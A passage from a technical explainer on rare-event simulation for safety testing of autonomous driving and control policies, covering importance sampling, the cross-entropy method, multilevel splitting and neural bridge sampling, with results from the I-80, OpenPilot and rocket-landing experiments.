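4. Refit the proposal by choosing the parameters that maximise the weighted sum of the log densities of the kept scenarios. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, this means moving its centre to their weighted mean.
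5. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches γ. Then draw a fresh, larger batch from the final proposal and compute the weighted estimate.

The temporary thresholds are needed because the first batch will probably contain no real failures. Corso and colleagues report that testers often set ρ between 1% and 20%. The weights in the third step ensure that the proposal is refitted to bad scenarios in the proportions the base distribution would produce. Without them, each round would amplify the previous round's distortion.

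In the braking example with ρ = 10% and very large batches, the first temporary threshold is 1.28, and the proposal's centre moves from 0 to 1.76. The second threshold is 3.04, and the centre moves to 3.32. The worst tenth of the next batch lies beyond 4.6, which is past the failure threshold of 4, so the method uses 4 instead and the centre moves to 4.23. A proposal centred there needs about 450 rollouts for a 10% relative error, so after three refits the proposal is nearly as good as the best normal proposal with that spread.

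Refitting in this way brings the proposal as close to the ideal q* as the family allows, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one distribution differs from another. In principle, this divergence severely penalises a proposal that neglects some of the failures. But the tester can compute it only from the scenarios in the batch, so failures missing from the batch add nothing to the penalty.

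The method also wastes information by discarding up to 99% of each batch when refitting. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) improves the method by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so that every rollout influences the fit.

### The I-80 experiments of 2018

O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to test two policies in their I-80 simulator. One policy had learned to drive by imitation and relied mainly on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The other was a neural network that used both lidar and rendered camera images. The method could change the other cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, and the 404 network weights that determined how those cars drove.

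Importance weights become unstable with so many dimensions, because a scenario's weight multiplies together the effects of all the changes. Suppose a proposal shifts each of 404 independent normal quantities by 0.3 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice in any one of them. The weights still average 1, but their mean square is about 6 × 10¹⁵, because almost every draw has a negligible weight and an extremely rare one has an enormous weight. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore kept the search close to the base distribution. Their method could move the average of each network weight by at most 0.01 and could not change its spread. These limits also kept the simulated drivers' behavior reasonably human.

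The researchers tuned the method on the lidar policy because simulations with the camera ran about 15 times slower, and they chose ρ = 1%. The search took 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts for the lidar policy and 20 rounds of 1,000 for the camera policy. The resulting proposals boxed in the car under test, made the cars behind it 20% faster, and made risky behaviour such as hard braking more frequent.

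The tables give estimated failures per 100,000 scenarios, with standard errors. The threshold is the smallest time-to-collision in seconds. The last column is the difference between the cross-entropy and naive estimates, divided by the standard error of that difference, using the larger naive run for the lidar policy.

**Lidar policy**

| Threshold | Naive, 1.3 million rollouts | Naive, 100,000 | Cross-entropy, 100,000 | Difference in standard errors |
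|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 1.98 ± 0.89 | +0.8 |
| 0.15 | 8.06 ± 0.79 | 10.0 ± 3.2 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | −0.9 |
| 0.19 | 133 ± 3 | 132 ± 12 | 108 ± 10 | −2.5 |
| 0.20 | 186 ± 4 | 185 ± 14 | 164 ± 14 | −1.5 |

**Camera policy**

| Threshold | Naive, 50,000 rollouts | Cross-entropy, 50,000 | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 | −1.1 |
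| 0.23 | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 | −1.1 |
| 0.24 | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 | −2.5 |
| 0.25 | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 | −1.3 |

(The original caption labels the camera results "non-vision", evidently by mistake.)

The two policies have no threshold in common, but the tables are enough to rank them over part of the range. A policy's failure probability never falls as the threshold rises, so the camera policy's probability at 0.20 is no higher than at 0.22, where the naive estimate is 11 in 100,000. The lidar policy's estimate at 0.20 is 186 in 100,000, about 16 times higher. The same reasoning puts the camera policy ahead up to 0.25, but it doesn't rank them at 0.14 or 0.15, where the scenarios are most dangerous.

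O'Kelly and colleagues' main claim is that the cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as naive Monte Carlo, which they describe as a speed-up of the same size. As the braking example shows, more failures don't necessarily make an estimate more precise, so the standard errors are a better guide. For the lidar policy, with 100,000 rollouts for each method, the cross-entropy variance was 4.4 times lower than the naive variance at a threshold of 0.15, 2.5 times lower at 0.14, and slightly higher at 0.20. For the camera policy, it was 4 to 8 times lower at the first three thresholds and higher at the fourth.

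These comparisons also leave out the rollouts used in the search. For the lidar policy, the search took 500,000 rollouts before the 100,000 that produced the estimate. Naive Monte Carlo with all 600,000 would have had a smaller standard error at every threshold in the table. The search for the camera policy took only 20,000 rollouts, and O'Kelly and colleagues saw similar behaviour with a tenth as many. Even counting those 20,000, the method has a smaller standard error than naive Monte Carlo at the first three thresholds for the camera policy, if its standard errors are right.

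### Why the I-80 estimates may be too low

Those standard errors may be unreliable. The cross-entropy estimate is below the naive one in seven of the eight rows, and by about 2.5 standard errors in two of them. If both methods were working properly, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in 80 comparisons.

Seven out of eight is less bad than it sounds, because the rows in each table are not independent. They use the same rollouts, and a run that fails at 0.22 also fails at 0.23, 0.24 and 0.25, so one unlucky sample can lower a whole column. The tables are therefore closer to two independent comparisons than eight. The naive camera estimates are also imprecise, since they rest on only about 6, 11, 23 and 36 failures. Chance could easily explain either table alone, but it is a less plausible explanation for both.

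Alternatively, the proposals may have undersampled some of the scenarios in which the policies fail. The search could only shift and reshape distributions with a single peak. If some crashes happen when surrounding cars box in the vehicle and others happen in open traffic, a proposal concentrated on the first kind will rarely produce the second.

The ends of the starting ranges are another possible cause. Under the base distribution, the density of each starting position, heading and speed falls to zero in proportion to the distance from the end of its range. O'Kelly and colleagues report that the learned distributions of starting conditions had half the variance of the base distribution. In the family they searched, the density of a distribution that narrow must fall faster than the cube of the distance from at least one end. The importance weights then grow without limit towards that end.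 If the policy fails in some scenarios all the way to that end, the estimate has infinite variance, and a standard error computed from the sample is unreliable.

O'Kelly and colleagues call the camera estimates better calibrated than the naive ones, but a smaller standard error doesn't show that. The large naive run contained about 1,700 failures of the lidar policy at a threshold of 0.19. A tester could check the learned proposal directly by computing the weight each of these failures would have had under it. A few enormous weights would show that the proposal gave too little probability to scenarios in which the policy fails.

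### Missing a failure mode

Suppose the policy in the braking example has a second failure mode and also crashes when x is −4 or less, say because it speeds up to follow a car that suddenly accelerates. This doubles the true failure probability to 6.33 in 100,000. A tester who knows only about the first mode centres the proposal on 4 and runs 10,000 rollouts. The estimate will almost certainly be close to 3.17 in 100,000, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of about 2%.

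The estimator is still unbiased, but in practice a test will almost certainly give about half the correct value, because the chance of drawing even one scenario from the second mode is about 1 in 160 billion. If that happened, the scenario's weight would be at least 26 billion, and the estimated "probability" would be over 2 million. These rare, huge estimates bring the long-run average up to the correct value.

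*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its setting, the policy fails when x is at least γ or at most −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred on γ. As γ grows, the true relative variance grows exponentially. Yet with a moderate number of rollouts, the estimate settles on the probability of the first mode alone, and the apparent error remains small. The underestimate is most severe when k is below 1, because the missed mode is then more likely than the first. If the second mode in the braking example began at −3, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 44.

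This error can reverse a comparison between policies, because it favors a policy whose failures lie where the proposal rarely samples. Suppose another policy has only one failure mode and crashes whenever x is 3.9 or more, which has a probability of 4.81 in 100,000, so it is safer than the policy with two modes. With a proposal aimed at hard braking, the tester would estimate about 4.8 in 100,000 for the safer policy and 3.2 in 100,000 for the other, and would choose the wrong one with great confidence.

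Arief and colleagues found the same problem in tests with known answers. In two dimensions, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution as its proposal gave estimates about 50% too low, even though their apparent relative error was mostly under 5%. A proposal with two peaks fixed this. In a five-dimensional test, the failures lay everywhere outside a ball around the origin. Proposals with 25, 50 and 75 peaks all gave estimates that were too low, although more peaks helped somewhat.

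More recent search methods can also concentrate on one kind of failure. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial truck's planning software in a simulated highway cut-in. They added noise to the position at which the truck perceived the other vehicle. In 2,000 naive runs, the truck never collided. They then used adaptive stress testing, which trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the noise, and 94.6% of its 300 runs ended in a collision. But nearly all the collisions followed one pattern, and the noise that caused them was extremely unlikely under the assumed noise model. A second method trained a diffusion model, a type of generative model, on successively more dangerous noise. It caused collisions in only 3.1% of runs, but these were more varied, and the noise that caused them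 was far more likely.

Warner and colleagues searched for failures in order to diagnose them and did not estimate a failure probability. The diffusion model would probably be the better starting point for estimating one, even though it found about a thirtieth as many collisions.

### Keeping a share of ordinary scenarios

The simplest protection is a defensive mixture, which takes some of its scenarios from the base distribution. If a share α comes from the targeted proposal s and the rest from the base distribution, the combined density is

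q(x) = αs(x) + (1 − α)p₀(x).

The mixture density is never less than (1 − α)p₀(x), so no importance weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 1/2, the weights are at most 2, and the variance is at most about that of naive Monte Carlo with half as many rollouts. Such a mixture would have ruled out infinite variance in the I-80 experiments.

A defensive mixture limits the damage from a missed failure mode, but it finds the mode no faster than naive Monte Carlo. In the two-mode example, 5,000 of 10,000 rollouts would come from the base distribution, and the chance that at least one of them fell in the second mode would be 15%. In the other 85% of tests, the estimate would still be half the true value, with a small apparent error. If a scenario from the second mode turned up, it would raise the estimate from about 3 to about 23 in 100,000, with a standard error almost as large, so the tester would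 at least see that something was wrong.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the limit on the weights to derive an upper bound that holds for any number of rollouts. Let W = 1/(1 − α) be the largest possible weight and V the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, in which a safe run counts as zero. Then, with probability at least 1 − β,

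p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

The proof divides each weighted outcome by W, which puts it between 0 and 1. The empirical Bernstein inequality then limits how far the average of these numbers is likely to fall below its expected value. Multiplying back by W gives the bound. The bound holds even if the proposal misses a failure mode, because the last term allows for rare outcomes that the sample may not contain.

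They tested the bound on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) that had to stay within a range of heights. Their model of the dangerous region did not include all the failures. With a million rollouts and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the upper bound on the failure probability was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for a binomial bound from naive Monte Carlo and a true value of about 1.37%. In a cruise-control test with a failure probability of 0.845%, the gap between the bound and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the naive bound.

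Those failures are fairly common, and for much rarer ones the last term dominates. At 95% confidence, that term is at least about 8.6/N however good the proposal is, and it is 17.2/N when α is one half. Certifying that p is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take at least 860,000 rollouts with this bound, compared with about 300,000 naive rollouts without a failure by the rule of three. In the two-mode example with 10,000 rollouts, the bound would usually be about 180 in 100,000, which is valid but 28 times the true value and too loose to rank policies whose failure rates differ by a factor of two.

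Gao and Karniadakis protect against missed failures by adding a heavy-tailed distribution to the proposal. Its density falls slowly with distance from the centre, so samples fall in remote regions more often than they would with a light-tailed base distribution. They reduce its share as the search proceeds. In their tests this gave faster and more accurate estimates, but the method doesn't guarantee that the search will find every failure mode within a given number of rollouts.

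### Using a surrogate model to find the failures

Renganathan and Booth use a surrogate model to choose which scenarios to test. After each batch of rollouts, they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the safety score in untried scenarios and the uncertainty of each prediction. From this they estimate the probability that each scenario would fail. The next proposal distribution gives more weight to scenarios that are both likely under the base distribution and have a high estimated probability of failure. Some rollouts also go to scenarios where the predictions are uncertain, since failures there can't be ruled out.

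The share of scenarios that the sampler draws from the base distribution tends to zero, but slowly enough that the number of these scenarios would grow without limit if sampling continued forever. Renganathan and Booth prove that the proposal converges to the ideal q* under certain assumptions, including that the surrogate becomes accurate.

They also use the surrogate in the final estimate. They first estimate how often it predicts a failure, which takes little computation because it doesn't require running the simulator. Then they use simulator rollouts to correct for cases where the surrogate and the simulator disagree. In one of their tests, this combined estimate was the most accurate of those they compared, while the ordinary weighted estimate, which uses only the rollouts, was consistently too low.

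That test had two dimensions and four separate failure regions. The five starting scenarios missed three of them, but the sampler had found all four after 45 simulator runs. The true failure probability was 9.1 in 100,000, and the estimate stabilized after about 200 runs. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 1.1 million runs for a 10% relative error.

The guarantee applies only in the limit of endless sampling, so it is weaker than this performance might suggest. In a test of a few hundred runs, the ordinary scenarios would be very unlikely to include a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Finding the failures therefore depends on the safety score changing smoothly enough for the surrogate to predict where they are. Renganathan and Booth's problems had two to five dimensions, and fitting such a surrogate to the I-80 simulator, which has more than 400, would be much harder.

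### Bounds that rely on the shape of the failure region

Arief and colleagues' remedy can give useful bounds for much rarer failures, but they have to assume that if a scenario causes a failure, any scenario at least as extreme in every respect also causes one. They call this orthogonal monotonicity. For example, if braking at levels 3 and 4 in two successive periods causes a crash, braking at levels 3 and 5 must too.

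If the policy survives a rollout at levels 3 and 4, then it must also survive every milder combination. Arief and colleagues treat every scenario that the safe rollouts don't rule out as a possible failure. The resulting region contains all the real failures, so its probability is an upper bound on p.

The region's jagged edge makes importance sampling inefficient. The method therefore trains a neural network to separate safe scenarios from failures, and adjusts the network's cut-off until it classifies a scenario as safe only if the rollouts have proved it safe. An optimiser then finds the most likely failure in each part of the resulting region, and the proposal gets a peak at each one. In the two-dimensional test, this produced two peaks instead of the 64 that the jagged region would have needed. The final estimate needs no further simulator runs, because it uses the network to classify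 scenarios as failures or safe.

The guarantee limits only underestimation. With enough samples, the estimate is unlikely to fall below the true failure probability by more than a chosen fraction. A poorly trained network makes the bound looser but doesn't invalidate it. In a test with a ten-step random walk, the upper bounds were up to 2.5 times the true value.

Arief and colleagues also tried the method on a standard car-following controller behind a car that braked and accelerated at random for a minute. They estimate that their method would take about 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for naive Monte Carlo. Plots of the simulated crashes looked consistent with monotonicity, which is plausible when the main danger is that the car ahead brakes too hard. Monotonicity is much less plausible for a camera policy in traffic, because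 a car that starts slightly further to the left may cause a collision, but one that starts even further left may be safely in the next lane.

Where the assumption holds, the method can also produce a lower bound by counting only the scenarios in which the policy must fail because it has already failed in a milder one. If the upper bound for one policy is below the lower bound for another, the first policy fails less often, and a missed failure mode can't explain the difference.

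## Reaching rare failures through a series of easier events

Importance sampling requires the tester to choose the general shape of a proposal distribution before knowing how the policy fails. Multilevel splitting doesn't require that choice. It starts from ordinary scenarios, keeps the ones that came closest to failure, and searches near those for others that come closer still. Sinha and colleagues cite a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particle transmission as an early source of the idea.

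### Six steps of one in ten

Suppose a policy fails in one of every million scenarios. The tester picks a falling series of safety scores, L₁ to L₆, with L₆ equal to the failure threshold γ. A tenth of all scenarios score L₁ or less, a tenth of those score L₂ or less, and so on down to γ. A scenario that scores γ or less has also passed every earlier level, so the failure probability is the product

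p = P(f ≤ L₁) × P(f ≤ L₂ | f ≤ L₁) × … × P(f ≤ L₆ | f ≤ L₅),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Each of the six factors is one tenth, and 1,000 independent rollouts are enough to estimate such a factor to within about 10%.

For the first factor, the tester draws 1,000 scenarios from the base distribution, and about 100 of them score L₁ or less. The second factor requires 1,000 scenarios that all score L₁ or less, in the proportions in which the base distribution produces them. The tester has only 100, so each one is copied ten times. Identical copies add no information, so the tester then moves them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a distribution by taking many small random steps. In a common version, each step works like this:

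1. Make a small random change to the scenario x, giving x′.
2. If x′ is less likely than x under the base distribution, continue with probability p₀(x′)/p₀(x). Otherwise go back to x.
3. Run the policy in x′. If the score is above the current level, go back to x.

After enough steps, the copies are almost like independent draws from the restricted distribution. About 100 of them score L₂ or less, and the tester then copies those.

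Nearly every step takes a rollout, so the method needs many more rollouts than the number of scenarios suggests. If the copies spread out perfectly, a 10% relative error in the final product requires 5,400 scenarios per level. With ten steps per scenario at each of the five later levels, the total is about 275,000 rollouts. Naive Monte Carlo would need 100 million for the same relative error.

### Choosing the levels during the test

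Nobody knows in advance which scores divide the probability into equal steps, so adaptive multilevel splitting sets each level from the latest batch of scores. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) uses the following version.

1. Draw N scenarios from the base distribution and run the policy in each.
2. Sort the scenarios by safety score and find the score that separates the safest fraction δ from the rest. This is the new level. If it would be below γ, use γ.
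3. Multiply the running estimate of p, which starts at 1, by the share of scenarios that score below the level.
4. Discard the safest scenarios and replace them with copies of randomly chosen survivors.
5. Move each copy T steps, rejecting any step that takes its score above the level.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches γ.

With δ = 10%, each round multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so reaching one in a million takes 131 rounds. Each round moves only a tenth of the scenarios, so K rounds require about N(1 + δTK) rollouts. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) notes that engineers also call the method subset simulation.

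The clearest theory covers an ideal case. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, assume that every replacement is a fresh, independent draw from the restricted distribution. They prove that the estimate is then unbiased, however many scenarios the tester discards per round. When N is large and each round discards only a few scenarios,

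relative error ≈ √(ln(1/p)/N).

For naive Monte Carlo, the corresponding formula has 1/p in place of ln(1/p). When the failure probability p is one in a million, 1/p is a million and ln(1/p) is 13.8. Splitting therefore takes about 1,400 scenarios at a time to reach a 10% relative error and, with ten steps per copy, about 190,000 rollouts in all. If failures become ten times rarer, naive Monte Carlo needs ten times as many rollouts, but splitting needs only about a third more.

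For common events, the steps take more computation than they save. With ten steps per copy, the formulas give a break-even failure probability of about 3 in 1,000. Bréhier and colleagues also show that discarding a single scenario per round minimizes both variance and computation. But that leaves only one scenario to move at a time, so the work can't be split across a thousand machines. A larger δ is slightly less accurate but finishes much sooner.

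Norden and colleagues describe adaptive splitting as unbiased, but the proof they cite assumes that replacement scenarios are independent and drawn from exactly the right distribution. Creating replacements by moving copies along a Markov chain introduces some bias and leaves the scenarios correlated. Both problems disappear only as the number of steps in the chain grows.

### When the copies don't spread out

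A chain mixes well if its state soon depends little on where it started. *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities* (Aylwin and Pinto, 2026) describes two ways a bad step size can prevent this. If the steps are too large, most of them land on scenarios above the current level, so the chain rejects them and the copies stay identical. If the steps are too small, the chain accepts most of them, but the copies remain close together. The usual remedy is to adjust the step size until the chain accepts a moderate share of steps, and to take more steps if the budget allows.

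Tuning doesn't help much when safe scenarios separate two groups of failures. A chain that has to stay below the current level can't cross the safe scenarios between them, so the method finds both groups only if the sample includes members of each at every level.

Suppose half of a policy's failures are sudden, meaning that a small change in the scenario turns a comfortable run into a crash. Few scenarios near these failures look dangerous enough to qualify at the intermediate levels. Suppose they make up 1 in 1,000 of the qualifying scenarios at one level. A sample of 1,000 independent scenarios from that level then has a 37% chance of including none of them. When that happens, and the chains can't reach them from elsewhere, the final estimate will be about half the true value, and the output will show no sign of the error. If the method is unbiased, the other 63% of tests must average about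 1.3 times the true value.

This is another form of the missed-failure-mode problem in importance sampling. Splitting is less prone to it because its starting scenarios come from the whole base distribution and the tester doesn't have to guess the shape of the failure region. But splitting works best when the safety score starts to fall well before a failure. If the score stays high until the moment of impact, the sampler can't use it to identify which scenarios are closer to failing.

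Poor mixing also makes the error formula underestimate the error, because a thousand scenarios descended from five ancestors contain much less information than a thousand independent ones. It is safer to repeat the whole procedure several times from new starting scenarios and measure how much the estimates vary, though this also underestimates the error if every repetition misses the same group of failures.

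### Branching a run partway through

Markov chain steps are necessary when the scenario determines the whole run in advance. Some simulators instead draw random numbers during the run, for gusts of wind or other drivers' actions. The tester can then copy a run when it reaches a level and continue each copy with new random numbers, so no Markov chain has to mix.

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proved that adaptive multilevel splitting gives an unbiased estimate for any number of runs and any measure of progress towards the rare event, provided the software handles details such as ties correctly. A poor measure of progress still increases the variance. In some of the paper's experiments, there were too few repetitions, and two measures gave confidence intervals that didn't overlap even though both estimates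 were unbiased. Researchers call this "apparent bias".

*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of splitting to a simulated lane change in which two self-driving cars move into the same middle lane from opposite sides. One car can detect the other when they are close enough, and it returns to its own lane if it predicts a collision within 10 seconds. Six nested ellipses surround each car, the smallest fitting tightly around its body. A run reaches a new level when the next pair of ellipses, one from each car, touches.

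Making the detection area about 10% wider reduced the estimated collision probability from 19 in 100,000 to 0.05 in 100,000. Naive Monte Carlo gave similar estimates for the two smallest areas (18 and 7.9 in 100,000) but found no collisions for the three largest.

Zaker and colleagues take those zeros as evidence that splitting is better, but the zero at the middle setting is a little odd. The nonzero naive results equal 180 and 79 collisions per million, which suggests a million runs per setting. If the splitting estimate of 7.6 collisions per million at the middle setting were right, a million naive runs would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing no collisions. Either there were far fewer naive runs at that setting, or the splitting estimate is too high.

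### The 2019 test of OpenPilot

Norden and colleagues applied adaptive splitting to OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma AI that steers, accelerates and brakes on highways while the driver supervises. By 2019 it was in more than 4,500 vehicles and had driven over 10 million miles. Norden and colleagues, who had no connection with Comma AI, call their test the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system.

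Much of the work was getting OpenPilot to run in a simulator. Its neural networks ran on a particular phone chip, and its modules exchanged messages in real time, so the same scenario could unfold differently from one run to the next. The researchers fed rendered images from the driving simulator CARLA to the networks through a fake camera, replaced the real clock with the simulator's, and made the control modules run in a fixed order. The splitting algorithm needed only the safety score from each rollout.

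Each scenario lasted up to 10 seconds on a kilometre of highway, with OpenPilot's car and five others, and was defined by 426 numbers. Of these, 404 were the same network weights as in the I-80 experiments, which set the other drivers' behaviour, and the remaining 22 set the weather and the cars' starting positions and speeds. The safety score was again the smallest time-to-collision, but now measured between the outlines of the cars, so every collision scored zero, which removes the flaw in the I-80 score. A rollout counted as a failure if the time-to-collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes crashes and extremely near misses.

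About 1 scenario in 10,000 ended in failure. At 20 metres per second for 10 seconds each, 10,000 scenarios cover roughly 1,250 miles, which gives Norden and colleagues' figure of one failure per 1,250 miles. The reference value came from about 160,000 naive rollouts, which would contain only about 16 failures at that rate. Sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from one failure in 800 miles to one in 2,200.

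The base distribution matters at least as much. Its weather rules produce rain in 42% of scenarios, far more often than it rains on most highways, and rain was one of the main causes of failure. The test also left out two of OpenPilot's protections. CARLA had no model of the radar that most cars running OpenPilot used, and the researchers didn't simulate the system that disengages when the driver stops watching the road. The 1,250-mile figure is best read as a result for this test, and is a poor guide to how often OpenPilot users crashed.

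Norden and colleagues ran splitting seven times with 450 starting scenarios and compared it with naive Monte Carlo using the same number of rollouts. Naive Monte Carlo was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000, but splitting did better for rarer ones. At the failure threshold, its estimates had up to ten times lower variance, although seven runs give only a rough estimate of variance.

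They then fitted a normalizing flow to the failures that splitting had found. A normalizing flow is a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one through a series of reversible steps. Reversibility makes the density of every point known, so the flow can serve as a proposal distribution for importance sampling. It produced about a thousand times as many failures as naive Monte Carlo. The variance was about a hundred times lower, even after they gave naive Monte Carlo extra rollouts to match those used for splitting. This second gain depends on splitting having found all the important failures, because the flow learns only from those examples.

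The failures formed four clusters, which differed in the weather (direct sun or rain) and in the relative speeds of the cars. In rain, OpenPilot misjudged the lane boundaries. In low sun, it lost track of the car ahead. During one of the sun crashes, the vision system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the lead car's position. But its position estimate had also shifted forward, and the planner used that estimate without accounting for the uncertainty, so the car accelerated into the lead car. Neither module failed outright, and testing them separately would probably have missed the problem.

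Developers have since adopted methods of this kind. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that included discussions with industry testers of driving systems, recommends subset simulation for estimating the failure probability of black-box systems in realistic traffic. The testers said they already used similar techniques, but that scenarios with many dimensions were a key limitation. Warner and colleagues, who tested commercial truck software in 2026, also sorted its failures into clusters and identified the moments in a run that most affected whether it ended in a crash.

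### Replacing hard levels with a gradual penalty

In 2020 Sinha and colleagues published neural bridge sampling, which changes splitting in several ways to help the chains mix. The first change is to the levels. Ordinary splitting excludes every scenario above the current level, however narrowly it misses. Neural bridge sampling keeps all scenarios but makes the safe ones less likely. At stage k, the unnormalized density of scenario x is

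ρₖ(x) = p₀(x) × exp(−βₖ × max(f(x) − γ, 0)).

A failing scenario keeps its full density, and any other scenario loses more density the further its score is above γ. In the rocket test, where a landing fails if it is more than 15 metres from the centre of the pad, a β of 0.1 leaves a landing at 14 metres with 90% of its density and one at 5 metres with 37%. At β = 0 the distribution is the base distribution, and as β grows it approaches the base distribution restricted to failures.

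Let Zₖ be the integral of ρₖ over all scenarios. Z₀ is 1, and the failure probability is

p = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × s_K,

where s_K is the share of scenarios at the last stage that fail. This is the same kind of product as before, with ratios of integrals in place of conditional probabilities.

A gradual penalty also lets the sampler use the gradient of the safety score, which gives the direction in which a small change to a scenario increases its danger most. But pushing every scenario in that direction would ruin the estimate. In one of Sinha and colleagues' tests, doing so squeezes a plane of scenarios onto two lines. Correcting for such squeezing requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation or don't exist.

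They use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead. This method treats a scenario as a ball on a landscape that is low where ρₖ is high. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a short time, and then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error. One force pulls the ball towards likely scenarios and another pulls it towards dangerous ones, with β setting the balance between them. The motion preserves volume, so the method needs no second derivatives.

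At each stage, the sampler chooses the largest β for which the estimated ratio of the new integral to the old one is at least α, which Sinha and colleagues set to 0.3. Each stage therefore multiplies the share of failing scenarios by about 3.3. A second condition keeps the final stage from raising that share above a chosen stopping value, s.

### Estimating each ratio with a bridge

The simplest way to estimate Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ is to average ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁ over the scenarios from stage k − 1. That ignores the scenarios from stage k, which the sampler has to produce anyway. Bridge sampling uses both sets by comparing each with a density halfway between them, √(ρₖ₋₁ρₖ):

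Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ ≈ (average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) over the old scenarios) / (average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) over the new ones).

If the halfway density has integral Z_B, the numerator of this fraction estimates Z_B/Zₖ₋₁ and the denominator estimates Z_B/Zₖ. Z_B cancels, leaving Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁, the ratio the tester wants.

The accuracy depends on how much the two distributions overlap. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, G, measures this overlap on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). With N independent scenarios at each stage, a single bridge has a relative mean-square error of

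(2/N) × (1/G² − 1).

The relative mean-square error is the average of the squared relative error, so 0.01 corresponds to an error of 10%. Reducing G from 0.9 to 0.5 makes it about 13 times larger.

Adding stages would increase the overlap but require more rollouts. Sinha and colleagues train a normalizing flow at each stage to map that stage's scenarios onto a standard Gaussian distribution. If every flow were perfect, neighbouring stages would be identical after the mapping and G would be 1. The integrals stay the same as long as the formula accounts for how much the mapping stretches or compresses each region. A chain can also explore a round Gaussian much more easily than a long, thin or curved region.

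Training the flows requires no extra rollouts, but evaluating the mapped bridges requires 2N per stage. With K stages and T chain steps per stage, the whole method requires N(1 + KT) + 2KN rollouts. In the tests, N was 1,000 and T was 8, so the extra evaluations made up about a fifth of the total.

### The error bound and its assumptions

Sinha and colleagues prove that if 1/G² is at most D for every pair of neighbouring stages, the relative mean-square error of the final estimate is at most

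2KD/N,

apart from terms that become negligible for large N. The bound comes from adding three contributions. The K bridges contribute at most 2K(D − 1)/N. Neighbouring bridges share scenarios, and the resulting correlation adds at most 2(K − 1)/N. Counting the failures at the last stage adds at most 2/N, provided that the stopping share s is at least one third. The sum is 2KD/N. With 1,000 scenarios, 11 stages and D = 1.5, the bound is 0.033, which corresponds to a relative error of about 18%.

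The proof assumes that N is large and that the chains have run long enough to mix. For the version with flows, it also assumes that training finds the best possible flow, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. The tester can estimate G from the same run that estimates p, but any group of failures the chains miss will be missing from both estimates, so the bound can't be used to check mixing.

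The number of stages grows in proportion to ln(1/p), and each additional stage adds both cost and error. The rollouts needed for a given accuracy therefore grow as the square of ln(1/p), compared with 1/p for naive Monte Carlo. The advantage over naive Monte Carlo is roughly proportional to

1/(p × ln(p)²),

which is about 44 times larger at one in a million than at 1 in 10,000. Ideal splitting improves at the same rate. Any advantage of neural bridge sampling over splitting has to come from smaller constants and better mixing, and only experiments can show how large it is.

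### Results on four test problems

Sinha and colleagues compared the methods on problems for which they knew the failure probability, either exactly or from 50 million naive rollouts.

The synthetic problem has two independent standard normal quantities, and a scenario fails if the second is at least 3 and the first is at least 3 or at most −3. MountainCar is the hill-climbing controller described earlier, started with a slight push. The other two problems are rocket designs. The thrust available for correcting course is 15% of the main engine's maximum in Rocket 1 and 10% in Rocket 2. More thrust makes landing safer but leaves less capacity for payload. Each landing scenario has 100 numbers that describe the wind over 20 seconds, five for each second.

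The table gives relative mean-square errors over ten trials, with roughly equal numbers of rollouts for each method (71,000 to 111,000, depending on the problem). The "expected" column is the theoretical value for naive Monte Carlo, and the "ideal" column is ln(1/p)/N, the value for splitting with perfect mixing.

| Problem | Failures per 100,000 | Naive, expected | Naive, measured | Splitting, ideal | Splitting, measured | Bridge without flow | Full method |
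|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.36 | 2.5 | 1.18 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| MountainCar | 1.6 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.012 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | 24 | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |

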